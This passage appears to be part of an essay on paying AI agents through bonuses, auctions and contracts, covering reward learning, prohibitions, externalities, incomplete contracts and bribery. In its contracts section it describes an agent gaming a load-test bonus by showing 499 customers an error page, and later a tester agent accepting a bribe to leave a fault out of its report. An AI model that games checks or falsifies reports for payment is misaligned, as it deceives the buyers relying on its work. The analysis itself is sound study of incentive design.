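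Learning from rewards takes many trials if the difference in pay is small. In the booking example, a bonus of $30 would earn the contractor $17 on average for careful work and $15 for careless work. A rational contractor that knows these numbers chooses careful work at once. A learning algorithm has only individual results to learn from, and these range from a loss of $10 to a gain of $30. It would need to try each method about 300 times to distinguish a $2 difference from luck (by two standard errors). With a bonus of $50, the averages are $35 and $25, and about 35 tries of each method would be enough. A buyer who deals with an agent that learns from its pay may therefore have to offer more than the theoretical minimum, or wait a long time for the bonus to have an effect.

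Training also happens at a different time from payment. A provider can make a model respond to prices in general by training it on earnings from thousands of simulated contracts. The shopkeeper's $25 doesn't train the model, because it is paid once, after training has finished.

### When no price works

An agent that responds to money may still have goals that no payment can change. If a tester would need $50 to work on a report that is worth $30 to the buyer, no price suits both, but this is not a failure, because the job is not worth doing. The theory is harder to apply to agents that would refuse at any price or that place no value on extra money.

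Payment can motivate an agent that doesn't value money, as long as the money can advance the agent's goal. Suppose a charity's agent has the sole goal of translating medical leaflets. It will accept $500 for a commercial job if the money pays for more translation than the job displaces. But if an agent's sole goal is to keep a particular secret, no payment gives it a reason to reveal the secret, because nothing the money could buy would make up for doing so.

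A fixed prohibition has the same effect on a single action. If a tester's owner forbids it to send customers' data to outside services, it will refuse to do so for $2,000 just as it would for $20. The parties should then change the job instead of the price. For $5, the contractor might create artificial customer records that work just as well. An auction that collects only prices would miss this solution, because the tester would bid nothing or drop out without the buyer learning why.

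A target can also make an agent stop responding to money. Suppose an owner tells his agent to earn $100 this week and gives it no reason to earn more. The agent has reached $100 when the shopkeeper offers it a bonus for careful work. Careful work costs $10, so the agent would end up at $100 or above if it succeeds, which counts as $100, and at $90 if it fails:

careful work = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $90 = $99

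careless work = $100

The agent prefers careless work, and a $1,000 bonus would not change that, because it places no value on earnings above $100. The day before, when it had earned only $50, the same bonus would have persuaded it to work carefully.

A deal can benefit both parties and still do more harm than good if it hurts outsiders. Suppose the contractor pays the tester $10 extra to finish by noon. Rushing costs the tester $4 and is worth $12 to the contractor, so together they gain $8, but the extra traffic costs other users of the server $15. Changing the $10 payment only shifts money between the contractor and the tester. The result improves only if somebody takes the other users' losses into account, for example through a tax, as Pigou proposed, or through bargaining, as Coase proposed.

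### What contracts leave to norms and courts

Payment depends on what the contract describes, and no contract describes everything the buyer wants. Suppose the shopkeeper promises a bonus if 500 simultaneous bookings do not crash her server. An agent could earn it by letting one customer book and showing the other 499 an error page. A human developer would know that she wanted all 500 people to be able to book. If he delivered the error page anyway, his reputation would suffer, and a court might decide that the contract implied a usable application.

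*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the objective a designer writes for an AI system to an incomplete contract, because the objective leaves out many things the designer wants. Culture and law supply many of the missing terms in contracts between people. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen draw on this work to argue that fully communicating a person's goals to an agent is far from trivial.

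A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of a booking system, so it may well recognise that the error page is a cheat. But it may not act on that knowledge when the bonus rewards cheating. If the agent responds to money, a larger bonus makes cheating more likely, just as a larger bonus in the multitask model makes an agent neglect qualities that the buyer doesn't measure.

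Courts can help after the fact, but only if there is somebody to sue. The shopkeeper can sue the developer over the error page, which gives the developer a reason to change the agent's instructions, use another model or check the agent's work. The agent learns of the judgment only if somebody adds it to a prompt or to training data. If the owner is hard to find, or the job is worth $100 and a lawsuit costs $5,000, whether the agent honors the missing terms depends almost entirely on how the provider trained the model.

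Before the work starts, a buyer can ask the agent to state how it understands the job and to report any case the contract doesn't cover. This takes a few tokens, whereas no one could write a contract that covers every case in advance. It works only if the agent reports its doubts even when it might lose the bonus by doing so, so the buyer should pay separately for the time spent on these questions.

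### Agents that respond to prices can be bribed

Providers could reply that training can make agents respond to money. Researchers have begun training models to follow explicit utility functions, one purely self-interested and another that also weighs what would happen if everybody acted the same way. An agent trained to maximise payment minus cost would fit the auctions and contracts much better than today's models do. A buyer could predict the effect of a $25 bonus without knowing how fairness affects the agent's choices.

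But such an agent responds to anyone's money. Suppose the contractor pays the tester $20 for an honest report, and the tester has also put down a deposit of $20. The maker of a faulty payment component offers the tester $30 to leave the fault out. If the contractor discovers this a quarter of the time and the tester then loses its fee and deposit, the expected loss is 0.25 × $40 = $10, so the tester takes the bribe. To deter a bribe of $40, the deposit would have to rise to $140, seven times the fee:

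0.25 × ($20 + $140) = $40

The contractor often can't know how large a bribe a third party would offer, and so can't know how large the deposit should be. An agent that never writes a false report needs no deposit against bribes of any size. Fable 5 tends to protect its partner even when that leaves it worse off, which makes it a poor fit for the theory but might make it a better choice for this job.

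If the agent counts only money that arrives in its owner's account, the owner is protected from an agent that would sell his secrets for its own balance, but the contractor is still exposed because the component's maker can pay the owner. An agent that maximises its owner's earnings would then hide the fault, and the owner may never ask where the money came from.

A provider could instead train an agent to respond to prices only in some matters. The agent could accept more money for faster work, a stronger model or a less convenient time, but refuse any offer to falsify a report or reveal a client's data. Such an agent would not satisfy quasi-linear utility, and an auction would have to treat the forbidden actions as unavailable instead of expensive. The provider would also have to decide in advance which actions to forbid and, like the parties to a contract, it can't foresee every case.

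Honest owners may profit from such limits if buyers can see them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* cites a 2025 experiment by Erlei on markets where experts know better than their customers what the customers need. Experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish rivals by handing their decisions to an agent with a published objective. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted AI experts less than human ones. But a published objective covers only the agent's instructions, and a buyer would still need evidence that the model follows them when someone offers it money to ignore them.
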